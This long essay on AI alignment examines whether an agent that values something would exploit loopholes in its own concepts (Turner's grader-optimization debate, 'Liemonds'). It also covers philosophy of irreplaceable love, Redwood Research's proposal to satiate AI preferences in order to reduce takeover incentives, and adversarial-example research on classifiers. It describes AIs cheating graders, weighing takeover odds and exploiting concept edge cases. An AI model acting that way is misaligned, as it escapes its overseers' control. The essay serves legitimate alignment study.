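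I think Shah has the stronger argument. The loop compares only five suggestions at a time, but each round starts from the winner of the last, and nothing limits the number of rounds. A thousand rounds can cover 5,000 modifications, and because the gains build on each other, the final plan may be very far from anything the agent would have thought of at the start. The loop avoids strange objects because its source of suggestions rarely produces them. A quantilizer's base distribution protects it in much the same way.

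### Mistakes value-child can still make

Turner accepts that value-child can be fooled. He expects that something that controlled everything the boy saw and wanted to minimize hard work would succeed in fooling him. One reader imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would cure his distraction, and asking a friend to operate, with fatal results. Turner agreed that value-child could make a mistake like that, and claims only that he doesn't go looking for such mistakes. Turner writes that someone can feed a diamond shard an input that fools it, but the shard "won't bid for a plan where it fools itself".

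So even if Turner is right that value-child wouldn't search against his own concept, he has no special protection when someone else does. A seller who tests a thousand products on him can still find his weak points.

Turner also describes something like outside search within a single mind. A person's desire for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop, and to dwell on how the purchase would stimulate the economy so that their altruism will go along with it. This is ordinary motivated reasoning, in which one value searches against another value's concept rather than its own. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its values to bargain with each other, but offers little support for this. The problem could matter a great deal for an AI that cares about people a little and about other things a lot. Its other values would be better served if it found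 something that its care for people accepted as a person but that took fewer resources to look after.

### Liemonds

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning future AI that learns the way a brain does, questioned who decides what counts as fooling the agent. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the AI ends up valuing diamonds according to its own concept of them. Where that concept differs from the programmer's, the programmer sees the AI exploiting an edge case, while the AI, Byrnes commented, is just "finding an awesome out-of-the-box way to make lots of diamonds". With grader-optimization, the mismatch is between the programmer and the grader. Byrnes thought these were the same problem, except that the programmer doesn't appear in Turner's version and is easy to forget.

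After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to unclear writing and sharpened the definition of grader-optimization. The new definition makes clear that Turner doesn't object to agents that use graders, but it doesn't remove the mismatch. When another reader asked what happens if the diamond shard assesses a plan differently than we do, Turner answered that the agent becomes more likely to take that plan, other things being equal.

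In Shah's version of the objection, an "almost-value-child" values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He is getting what he values, and nobody has fooled him. Turner had complained that the parts of a grader-optimizing design work against each other, because the actor looks for ways to trick the grader and the grader has to resist them. Shah answered that instilling values creates the same conflict between the humans, who try to get the values right, and the AI, which looks for whatever scores highest on the values it has.

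Turner answered that a child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. That is true, and it shows a difference in degree, since a grader-optimizer gains from making the gap as wide as possible and the child doesn't. But if the child chooses everyone's coffee, the parent still gets mocha instead of the latte they prefer.

The clearest version of this objection is in an exchange under *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* (2023). A critic of Turner's argument invented "Liemonds", fakes that take far fewer resources to make than diamonds but that the AI's concept of a diamond also covers. The AI is deciding whether to simulate other superintelligences, research how to make diamonds, or research how to make Liemonds. It suspects that a superintelligence could hack it, so it rules out the simulations, as Turner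 predicts. It then chooses Liemonds because it can make vastly more of them. Its reflection has worked perfectly but doesn't warn it against this choice, because the choice isn't a mistake by the AI's own standards.

The critic's opponent asked why the AI would ever think of Liemonds, which are made by a different process from diamonds. Training rewarded thoughts about geology and synthesis, and never rewarded thoughts about loopholes in a concept. An AI that wants diamonds will read about them and ask jewellers. Most of what it learns will be about real diamonds and will sharpen its concept of them.

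The opponent compared this to drawing 10,000 pictures from a program that generates realistic faces and keeping the five that a face classifier scores highest. The classifier would score some meaningless patterns higher than any face, but the opponent bet that all five pictures would still show faces, because the generator almost never produces such patterns. The critic accepted the prediction but replied that the method stays safe only if finding a pattern that fools the classifier takes more selection than picking the best of 10,000, which is about 13 bits, since 2^13 is 8,192.

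The critic also thought that the opponent was picturing a rather dull agent. An agent can think of things it has never encountered, as Nikola Tesla did when he invented a three-phase motor. Suppose a person puts a high value on saving lives. It occurs to them that people uploaded into a pleasant simulation, where they could do things together, would count as alive, so they start helping people freeze their heads for later uploading. Everything this person learned about saving lives came from cases involving people with bodies and genes, and the plan is a weird hack relative to what evolution selected for. But the person is only looking for ways to save lives, not probing the concept of a living person for weaknesses.

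This seems to me the best example in the exchange, because it is so close to a superstimulus-human and it isn't obvious that the person has made a mistake. An AI inventive enough to be useful will come up with cases its trainers never considered, and it will have to classify them somehow.

The problem may arise even without an invention. Shah imagined a diamond-valuing AI that discovers how to save 0.001% of its energy by letting in slightly more impurity. Across fleets of factories the saving is huge, so the AI has to decide how impure a diamond can be. Turner's side can answer that the AI can foresee that a series of such decisions would leave it making things it now considers clearly not diamonds, and can commit itself to a limit before it starts. That works against gradual drift, but not against a Liemond, which the AI considers a diamond from the outset.

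### Self-deception and counterfeit money

An example from the same exchange shows what Turner's argument covers and what it doesn't. Suppose an agent wants a million dollars. It could alter its own mind to believe it has the money, but it rejects this plan because it predicts a future in which it has the belief and no money. It could also print a million dollars in counterfeit notes. If its concept of money includes good counterfeits, it predicts a future in which it is rich, and goes ahead.

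The critic's opponent found the counterfeiter implausible, because the agent would have to know about counterfeits when planning but fail to recognize them when evaluating, although both processes draw on the same picture of the world. This is a fair point about some fakes, but an agent can also know that its notes are counterfeit and not mind.

Suppose the agent rates a candidate highly, then learns everything about it, including how it came to exist, what is inside it, and how it differs from the examples the agent learned from. If the agent then rates it much lower, the high rating was an error that the agent can recognize. A reflective agent has good reason to avoid such candidates and any search likely to produce them. If the rating stays high, the agent's concept does include the candidate, and the agent would find nothing to object to on reflection.

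Any agent that cares about what people feel would reject a superstimulus-human that was only a lifeless doll with a perfect smile. Oliver Habryka's example is an idealized human that the AI is supposed to understand completely and still prefer to us, and Turner's argument offers no protection against that. A commenter on Turner's essay blamed "genuine vagueness where precision matters" for other outcomes that involve no trickery, such as an AI that values humans and decides to keep them alive but comatose, or to kill them all and preserve their history.

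A richer concept helps a reflective agent more than it helps a pure maximizer. If the AI's concept of a person includes memories, wishes and relationships as well as faces and speech, full information can lower a candidate's rating in many more ways. The AI would then recognize more of the possible fakes as errors and want to avoid them. A maximizer benefits less because it keeps searching for fakes that the concept still rates highly.

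Whether an agent would search against its own concept also depends on how it regards that concept. The critic's opponent assumed an AI that treats "diamond" as a pointer to something in the world, which it might have misunderstood and can look up. Such an AI could learn about Liemonds and conclude that it had been wrong to count them. An AI that takes its present concept as the definition of what it wants would have no reason to change it after learning what jewellers mean by the word. Turner's argument is much stronger for the first kind of AI, but the exchange doesn't establish which attitude training would produce.

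### Whether an agent would go on caring in this way

Another commenter on Turner's essay accepted shards as a description of most people most of the time, but expected a powerful AI to outgrow them. In the commenter's example, value-child moves to a tropical island to live with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His lessons are now recorded videos that he can put off forever. Nothing there triggers the habits that kept him working at school. To get anything done, he has to notice what those habits were for and make "working hard" an explicit goal, which he can then maximize.

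The commenter thought that a maturing AI would do this with all its values and eventually merge them into one function. Goodhart's law would then apply in full. The AI might even decide that its care for humans, together with its other values, had always served a more abstract purpose that doesn't need humans.

The reply was that very few children who start out with values like "don't kill" and "be a good friend" abandon them for an ideology when they grow up, because their existing values lead them to reject it. Someone who values time with their family doesn't spend years working out a formula for the value of that time. What we know about people supports this reply, but people can't edit their own minds, and have never had to apply their values to anything like the range of options a superintelligence would have.

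The argument also applies to some AI systems better than others. According to Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 2*, when a language model produces a particular output as part of a skilful plan, the reason is almost always that a human would produce it in similar circumstances, whereas the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects in future would almost always produce it because it belongs to an explicit plan the AI wants to carry out. An AI that imitates people has no particular tendency to search against its own concepts, so the dispute between Turner and the critics is mostly about AI that plans. Byrnes's description of language models fits one trained only to predict text better than one that has also been trained heavily on completing tasks for reward.

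Byrnes's later work partly supports Turner. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes what Byrnes calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes so as not to become addicted. Much as Turner describes, a reflective agent here avoids an experience that would corrupt its desires. Byrnes expects advanced AI to protect its desires in this way by default, but an AI with a bad concept would protect that concept too.

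The same essay discusses a plan to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AI, make it an overwhelmingly strong desire, and then limit any further changes to what the AI wants. This would stop the AI from learning to exploit errors in its reward, but the AI would have to extend a fixed concept to situations that nobody had in mind when they chose it. Byrnes calls the choice between these two dangers "pick your poison", and has become more pessimistic about the plan since proposing a version of it in 2023.

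Human compassion sometimes extends surprisingly well to unfamiliar beings. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to vaporize a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out, and even if the aliens had no faces and communicated by gurgling. On Byrnes's account, people learn compassion with the help of crude built-in detectors for things like faces and voices. The brain adjusts its learned model of other people when they are present and keeps using it when they aren't. So a concept that starts from cues not much better than those a gull chick relies on can come to cover beings that show none of those cues.

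The agent's concept can also cover too much. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries about an AI that spends resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears, and about one that cares as little about people as people do about bacteria. Recognizing people correctly wouldn't be enough, because the AI could still maximize one feature of their lives at the expense of the rest. An AI that felt only sympathy, and so wanted people to have as much pleasure as possible, might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip.

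Byrnes's tentative remedy is to add something like the human desire for approval, which leads people to take pride in being honest and helpful. Although this resembles evaluation-child's motive, Byrnes points out that people can care how they would appear to a cartoon character without wanting to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist. They could still look for plans that would trick the character they imagine, as evaluation-child does with his mother, but hardly anyone does. Wanting a good evaluation is apparently harmless in people when it is one motive among many. Byrnes is less sure that it would stay harmless in an AI far more powerful than anyone whose approval it wanted.

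## Care for particular people, and care that can be satisfied

Turner argued that a caring agent wouldn't search against its own concept. For some kinds of care, there may also be nothing for such a search to find.

Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, discusses a $2.3 million project to clone a dog named Missy. Her owners accepted that the clone would not be Missy, but hoped to go on loving in the new dog whatever had been lovable in the old one. Grau thinks the owners weren't sentimental enough, though some critics called them too sentimental. If they could so easily transfer their love to another dog with the same coat and playfulness, perhaps they had only ever loved those traits.

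If an owner cares about a dog's qualities, every possible dog can be scored on them, and there is a highest possible score. A clone of Missy would suit this owner as well as Missy does, and a shinier, more playful dog would suit them better. Only Missy can satisfy an owner who cares about Missy herself. But someone who cares about Missy also cares whether she is healthy and content, and both come in degrees.

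Making a concept richer doesn't turn the first kind of care into the second. Grau imagines that a close friend moves permanently to a planet exactly like Earth, while an exact duplicate takes over her job and her place in your life. Most people would feel they had lost something. The duplicate has every quality the friend had, so even a perfect concept of those qualities would give both women the same score. To tell them apart, the concept would have to include history, namely which of the two you have known all these years.

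### Trading up

Philosophers call this the problem of "trading up". If you love Amy because she is funny and kind, and Bob turns out to be funnier and kinder, you seem to have a reason to leave Amy for Bob. Hardly anyone thinks love works like that, but it is difficult to explain why it doesn't. Grau quotes Robert Nozick's remark that love doesn't transfer even to someone who "scores" higher on the same characteristics.

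Nozick's own explanation, in the essay "Love's Bond" (1989), is that lovers form a "we" that becomes part of each person's identity. Trading up would destroy that "we", and with it part of oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) reports Neera Badhwar's objection that someone who loved another person in this way could never stop loving them, whatever they became, which sounds more like addiction than love.

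Niko Kolodny argues instead that you have reason to love Amy rather than Bob because your relationship with Amy is itself valuable, while Bob, however charming, is a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to answers that rest on shared history, because having loved someone in the past doesn't obviously justify loving them now, once the qualities that first justified the love have faded. Kolodny has a better reply to this objection, since his answer relies on the relationship's value and not just its history. But care based on such relationships would protect few people from a powerful AI, which would have no such relationship with most of us.

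David Velleman's *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999) borrows Kant's distinction between price and dignity. We can exchange things that have a price without loss, but every person has dignity, which makes comparing people's worth meaningless. Velleman also distinguishes ends that are results to bring about, such as a finished house, from ends that already exist, such as a person, whom we should value as they are. He describes love as an awareness of this value that disarms our emotional defences, and he thinks it has no particular aim.

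Love without an aim gives a search no target. Because it takes the person's existence for granted, it also gives no reason to manufacture better persons. But it needn't include any standing desire to help, so an AI that valued people only in this way might refuse to use them as raw material and still do nothing else for them. This weakness is more relevant here than the usual objection to Velleman, which is that he can't justify loving one person rather than another if everyone has the same dignity. That objection is a problem for a theory of romance, but it hardly matters to whether an AI would spare eight billion strangers.

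In *The aesthetics of coming to know someone*, Lewis defends loving people for their qualities. Lewis argues that the trading-up problem arises only if we think of lovable qualities as coarse ones, such as "intelligent" or "witty", which we can recognize in a stranger. The qualities that justify love are so detailed that we can learn them only through a relationship. Lewis compares this to a favourite album. Hearing that another band has made a more soulful one may give you a reason to listen to it, but not yet a reason to love yours less.

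This works well for people, who know very few others in such detail. A designer who could inspect every thought of a being it had built would not have that limit. Even Lewis's listener has a reason to try the other album.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen extended the preference for particular things beyond love. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Part of the bias comes from a thing's special relation to someone, as with a grandmother's ring. But Cohen also thought we can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, even if we have no connection with it.

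Cohen didn't make the bias absolute. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes it as an inequality. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets, then replacement is justified only when

y − x > Δ(x)

A fixed bias toward existing individuals protects them only if the search for replacements is small enough. Suppose an existing dog scores 0 and gets a bonus of 5 for existing. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of a thousand designs scores about 4.6, which is too low to replace the dog, but the best of a million scores about 6.9, which is enough. With heavy-tailed errors, even the best of a thousand would replace the dog, because it scores about 14, almost all of it error.

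Bader raises a different problem. The replacement gets its own bonus as soon as it exists. Suppose the bonus is always 5, the existing thing is worth 10, and two possible replacements are worth 12 and 16. Cohen's rule allows the replacement worth 16 and forbids the one worth 12. But if someone makes the one worth 12 anyway, the rule then protects it, because the better alternative beats it by only 4, which is less than the bonus. Counting each one's bonus, the total has risen from 15 to 17. An AI that followed this rule but wrongly replaced humanity would afterwards have a reason to keep the replacement and no reason for regret.

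Bader concludes that appealing to extra value is the wrong approach, and that it is more promising to say existing things have a status we must respect. This is close to Velleman's view of persons. There needn't be any score high enough to outweigh such a status.

Other philosophers doubt that existence matters in itself. The blog post *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008) reports that a participant at a workshop with Cohen argued that some feature must justify preferring the existing thing, perhaps its actual existence or its history with us. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximize value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable. History is then one value among others, and a good enough replacement might outweigh it.

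Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them and severing those attachments is painful. This explains why we should keep a shabby park that the neighbours love. On its own, this reason protects humanity less well, because if an AI replaced everyone at once, nobody would be left to feel the loss.

### Existing people and possible ones

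Paul Christiano's hope that AI will be kind resembles Cohen's conservatism. By "kindness" he meant caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a large sacrifice. Beings qualify for this care because they exist and want something, and they don't have to be good examples of anything.

Oliver Habryka expected this preference for existing beings to break down under reflection. He thought a reflective mind might give nearly all its consideration to minds that could exist. He also thought it more likely than not that he would come to this view himself, with no special concern for beings alive in 2022 over possible ones that seemed "cooler". Christiano read this as impartiality between existing and uncreated beings, an attitude he associated with utilitarians and considered rare. He didn't believe that people who thought for long enough would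 give up 99% of their kindness to existing agents.

Habryka said impartiality wasn't his main point. He suspected that "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" were all confused concepts that a wiser mind would replace. For example, he feels some kindness towards rats, but doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something. On reflection, his kindness might turn out to be for an idealized rat that is not much like a real one.

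Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found it implausible that most people would, on reflection, choose human extinction to use the resources for something better. He could imagine ending spare copies of himself, partly because he already endorses that, but he would probably keep alive anyone who preferred to go on existing.

The literature on love gives some support to both sides. Grau finds that people can accept that a perfect duplicate of their friend is possible and still regard the friend as irreplaceable, so this attachment doesn't depend on a mistake that reflection would correct. But in Plato's *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima recommends almost exactly the course that Habryka predicts. A lover starts with one beautiful body, realizes that others are beautiful too, becomes less attached to the first, and finally loves goodness itself. Badhwar also eventually concluded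 that a beloved is replaceable in principle, though hardly ever in practice. Careful thinkers have reached different conclusions, which fits Habryka's claim that reflection on such concepts is chaotic, but also makes it hard to be confident that an AI would end up with no concern for existing people.

One reply to Habryka was that a kind agent would steer its reflection away from horrifying results, but whether this helps depends on what the agent cares about at the start. If it cares about particular people, a future without them is a loss by its present standards, so it has a reason to avoid any line of thought that leads there. An agent that cares about human qualities would instead see progress in a future full of beings that show those qualities more fully, so it would have no reason to avoid that future.

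The reply also assumes that the agent can predict where its reflection will lead. Habryka thinks it can't, because small differences in starting point produce very different conclusions. But an agent could know that it can't tell which of its commitments will survive a long period of rethinking, and make promises before starting. Greenblatt expected many people and aliens to do something similar.

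### A narrow target

Even a lasting care for people who exist could be the wrong kind of care. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI somehow acquires a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on it. They then list ways this could still go badly. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

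In one scenario, the AI grants any wish that anyone makes, within a small budget and without safeguards, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for it to end. In another, the AI decides that all living things count nearly equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. In a third, it preserves humanity but edits people to suit its other preferences, as conservationists might do with mosquitoes and agonizing parasites if they could rewrite nature.

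The nematode paradise requires no search. An AI with that concept of a person makes its mistake as soon as it meets a nematode, and acts on it. The AI that grants wishes doesn't search either, since it only responds to requests. The most destructive of billions of wishes determines what happens, which is a kind of selection, but nobody has to compare the wishes. Only the edited humans come from a search, in which the AI considers versions of people that don't exist and prefers one.

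An agent that only reacts can do enormous harm with a wrong concept if it is powerful enough. A dog lover who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk does little damage, mainly because calling to a fox has few consequences. An AI that redesigned a planet in response to a similar mistake could do enormous harm without searching for a superstimulus.

Christiano rejected the idea that helping people in a way they like requires a rare and precise kind of caring. Ordinary people who want to help ask what the other party wants, and if told "not that", they try something else. Asking would prevent many failures that come from a wrong concept, because it lets the people concerned correct it. It would help less with unguarded wishes, where people get exactly what they ask for.

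The list also doesn't show how likely each misreading is. An AI that learned the phrase "free people getting what they want" from human writing would probably find some readings much easier to learn than others, even though there may be a thousand bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we overlook the bad readings because we usually deal with other humans, who share most of our values. They accept that an AI could in principle aim at whatever humans are trying to do, without a complete list of our desires, but they don't think current training methods can reliably produce such an AI.

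### When enough is enough

A different way to remove the reason for searching is to have care that stops at enough. If *U* is a candidate's score, a care that saturates at level *c* gives it

min(U, c)

Every candidate that scores *c* or more is then equally good, so the agent can take the first one it finds and no longer has a reason to seek an abnormally high score.

Stopping early protects the agent much as a quantilizer's random choice does, and it makes a large difference when errors have heavy tails. In the earlier example, an agent that accepts the first candidate scoring 3 or more looks at about 22 candidates on average. The one it accepts has an expected true value of about 0.9, compared with almost zero for the highest-scoring of a million candidates.

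The most detailed proposal for using saturation concerns what an AI wants for itself. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, compares such wants to hunger. Hunger doesn't make anyone a bad person, but almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. Likewise, an AI that wants high marks from its grader has a reason to cheat if that is how it gets them. The paper suggests giving the AI nearly all of what it wants, as long as it isn't caught undermining its developers' control.

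In Redwood's example, an AI called Alex wants developers to compute a training update using a reward of 1, and doesn't care whether anyone ever uses the updated model. Developers can do this after every task at little cost, and add a small bonus for good work. In practice, they would look for an offer that the AI values as much as, say, a 99% chance of getting what it most wants among the things that are inexpensive to provide. If the AI is 90% sure that they will keep honoring the offer, it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success is above about 89% (0.99 × 0.9).

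The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The AI's unintended wants are nearly all cheap. Influence over the models that a company actually deploys is not.
- The AI believes that its developers will keep their promise.
- The AI isn't already confident that it could take control.

If the first assumption fails, satiation can backfire. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose wants are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once the easy wants are satisfied, the AI acts mostly on the ambitious ones, although it could still lose what it was given if it gets caught. Training a satiated AI to work harder might also leave it unsatisfied with what it was given before. Redwood doesn't expect the method to keep working once AIs are vastly more powerful than people.

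There is little evidence about what present models want. In the post's test of a version of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of this kind, though in some samples it chose a donation to charity.

Saturating care for people would have a drawback that hunger doesn't. Once the AI had done enough for us, its other wants would determine what it did with everything else. Those wants would give it a reason to meet the same standard with as few resources as possible. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI that can't spare much matter for humans scans their brains and runs them in a simulation, which it then leaves alone.

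The agent might also never feel sure that it has done enough. Someone who wants only one healthy dog can still spend a fortune making sure it stays healthy. To stop searching, an agent has to be content with having enough and with being only fairly sure that it does.

### Editing the person one cares about

Caring about a particular individual rules out replacing them, but not changing them. Missy's owners could have trained her, dyed her coat or, with better technology, rewritten her genes. She would still have been Missy after each small change, and each change could have raised her score. A search over edits to one dog can therefore explore as wide a range of traits as a search over many dogs.

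A commenter in the debate about AI kindness expected this to be the normal result of caring with unlimited power. In the commenter's examples, people who love their country would rewrite large parts of its culture if they could, perhaps until others who loved the country found it abhorrent, and people who love dogs would make them more obedient and less messy. The commenter's counterexample was friendship, since most people would not want to remake their friends to their own taste. The commenter thought this was because people had pushed back against bad care for thousands of years, and doubted that AI training would include anything similar.

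Badhwar's objection to Nozick is also relevant here. If love survives any change in the other person, it places no limit on what the lover may change, but if it depends on the person's present qualities, it can end when they age or fall ill. Velleman's version of love avoids part of this dilemma because it values people as they are. An agent that cared in this way would see a person as someone to respect rather than improve.

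Asking for people's consent before changing them may not be a sufficient safeguard. An AI that cared about what existing people want would ask, and most would refuse to become something unrecognizable. But Soares answered Christiano that people's preferences aren't very consistent. They might accept every step in a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. An AI that chose which changes to offer, and in what order, could find such a series without overriding a refusal. It would then be searching against people's own concept of a change for the better, much as a breeder searches against a buyer's concept of a dog.

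Christiano thought that respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy, which would count against steering them like this. Another participant imagined humans meeting weaker aliens and asked whether, at worst, humans would just leave them alone. An agent can leave people alone without comparing versions of them, but it would also leave them with their diseases.

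## Experiments in which researchers search against a network's concept

For more than a decade, researchers have run experiments on image classifiers much like the imaginary one in which a vet compares a million designs. A classifier is a network trained to name what a photograph shows. For each kind of object, it learns to compute a score, which serves as its concept of that object. Anyone with a copy of the network can search for the image with the highest dog score and then check whether it shows a dog.

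Searching against an ordinary classifier's concept usually doesn't give good results, but some ways of training the network and of searching work much better than others.

### Images that fool classifiers

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used a program that made random changes to a set of images, kept the ones that a trained network scored highest for some class, and repeated this thousands of times. The network became more than 99% confident that some of the images showed a robin, a cheetah or a peacock, though to people they looked like static or abstract patterns.

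The patterned images closely resemble Tinbergen's striped rod. A winner for "baseball" had red stitching on white but no ball, and one for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of the water. Many winners repeated the same element many times. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. A classifier only has to learn what separates each class from the others, and red stitching separates baseballs from other classes very well.

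Researchers now usually search with gradients, which is much faster than breeding. The network's score changes smoothly with each pixel, so calculus gives the direction in which to nudge every pixel to raise it. To see how powerful this is, suppose the score is a weighted sum of *d* pixel values, and every weight is either *w* or −*w*. Nudging each pixel by a tiny amount ε in a random direction typically changes the score by about

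ε × w × √d

because most of the nudges cancel out. Nudging each pixel in its favourable direction changes the score by

ε × w × d

which is √d times as much. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the chosen nudge is about 443 times as strong as a typical random one of the same size. A random nudge would get every direction right only once in 2^196,608 tries. A network that merely responds to photographs will never meet such an image by chance, but someone with its gradients can find one in a single step.

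The explanation also applies fairly well to real networks, though they aren't weighted sums. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to a study of language models' preferences, credits Goodfellow and colleagues with showing in 2014 that many tiny changes to an input can together change a network's answer. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples, and many look like normal photographs to a person.

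### Why accurate networks have such errors

Zack Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains why it is hard to believe that the errors are bugs, quirks of one training run that don't matter on ordinary photographs. We wouldn't expect separately written programs to share a bug, but an image optimized to fool one classifier often fools others too, and they may even give it the same wrong label.

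Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the network uses patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Suppose you alter photographs of birds until a network calls them bicycles, alter photographs of bicycles until it calls them birds, and give every picture the network's wrong label. A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures does well on ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles, so the faint patterns added by the search must carry information about what birds and bicycles look like.

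On this account, the classifier's concept is in one respect richer than ours, because it includes features of real birds that we miss. Those features no longer indicate a bird when someone adds them to a picture of a bicycle. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, rather than random noise in the score.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues found another source of error in a problem simple enough to check exactly. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no mistakes on 10 million test points. But the boundary it learned was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes had the wrong length, so it passed inside the smaller sphere in some places and outside the larger one in others. The network therefore misclassified some points on both spheres,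 in regions so small that random testing missed them. It resembles the second vet, who is nearly perfect on ordinary dogs but unsafe to rely on in a large search.

### Training a classifier against a searcher

If a search can find the errors, developers can run one during training and correct what it finds. Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote this *adversarial training* as a contest. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, δ for a change to the image and *L* for the network's error. The developer wants

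min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, an attacker looks for the most damaging change no larger than ε, and in the outer part, a developer adjusts the network to do well even against that attacker. This training generally takes a larger network than ordinary training does, because the network has to be right about every image within ε of each photograph.

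Madry's team trained a network to resist adversarial changes to handwritten digits, then attacked it with larger and larger changes. The network classified the digits correctly until the changes no longer looked like noise. The attack made it misread a 9 by deleting part of the loop, which left a shape that a person would also read as a 4 or a 7. It turned an 8 into a 3 by erasing the middle of the left side.

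In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) started from a blurry random image with roughly the colours and layout of a class, then changed it in gradient steps to raise the classifier's score for that class. When the classifier had been adversarially trained, this produced a recognizable picture of the right object, even though the classifier had not been trained to generate images.

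This is the best evidence so far that improving a concept can protect a searcher. The improvement came from training on the worst cases that a search could find, which fits the earlier conclusion that rare, large errors matter more than average accuracy. But the evidence is limited, because the search started from a sensible place and could move only a fixed distance. The classifier also judges only how things look, which is enough for a picture of a dog but not for a living dog.

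The search method matters as well as the training. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Whitaker took ordinary versions of CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, and searched for the image that best fitted a caption. Searching pixel by pixel gives noise, so they built the image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to full resolution, and optimized all the layers together. This produced recognizable pictures without any adversarial training. The network apparently already contained a good deal of information about how things look, which the pixel search had not used.

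People also have weak points of this kind. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained image classifiers, then searched for small changes to pictures that altered how the networks classified them. The same changes altered how people classified the pictures when they saw them for up to 0.8 seconds. The largest changes had a size of 30, on a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. As in the weighted sum, the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Because nobody has gradients for a human brain, the researchers needed a network that responds to images much as people do to find the right direction.

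### What this means for a system that searches

Davis is fairly hopeful about learned concepts but worried about search. Learned concepts don't seem to leave out vital ingredients, as early writers on AI risk feared programmers would when specifying an AI's values. Image generators draw faces with nostrils, even though no programmer specified them. But a function that judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs isn't safe to use for "an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs".

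The essay traces the disagreement about whether training can fix this to a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns, and thought no practical amount of computing power would remove them before a powerful intelligence could find them. Christiano guessed that classifying every altered image correctly just takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. Davis, who claims no expertise, thinks the results on human perception suggest that Christiano may be right.

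A commenter under the essay points out that adversarial training requires the developer to specify in advance what the attacker may do, and to have correct labels. For a superintelligence that is trying to improve the universe, the specification would presumably have to allow anything. The developer can reuse the old label for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, but nobody has a label for a strange new kind of being. Asking people to supply one is slow, and adversarial examples may fool people too.

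Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had explicit safety training. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training, but attackers still succeeded more often when they used more computing power. At the sizes tested, attack improved faster than defence, although the trends suggested that defence might eventually gain the advantage.

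In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted that image classifiers' accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images would level off at about 90%. Their best network reached 74%. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct.

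### The most probable image is not a typical one

Generative models add a different problem, which appears even if the concept has no errors. Such a model learns how probable each image or text is. Researchers can get an output from it by *sampling*, which draws one at random in proportion to its probability, or by *maximizing*, which searches for the most probable one.

A biased coin shows why these can give such different results. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and you toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are roughly 10^28 sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so you have about an 8% chance of getting exactly 60 heads and will almost certainly never get 100. The most probable sequence is therefore extremely untypical, and it would mislead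 someone who had never seen the coin.

Something similar is true of photographs. The hairs of a dog's coat can lie in countless arrangements, so each exact arrangement is very improbable. A smooth brown patch can vary in far fewer ways, so a picture made of smooth patches can be more probable than any detailed photograph, even though nearly all photographs are detailed.

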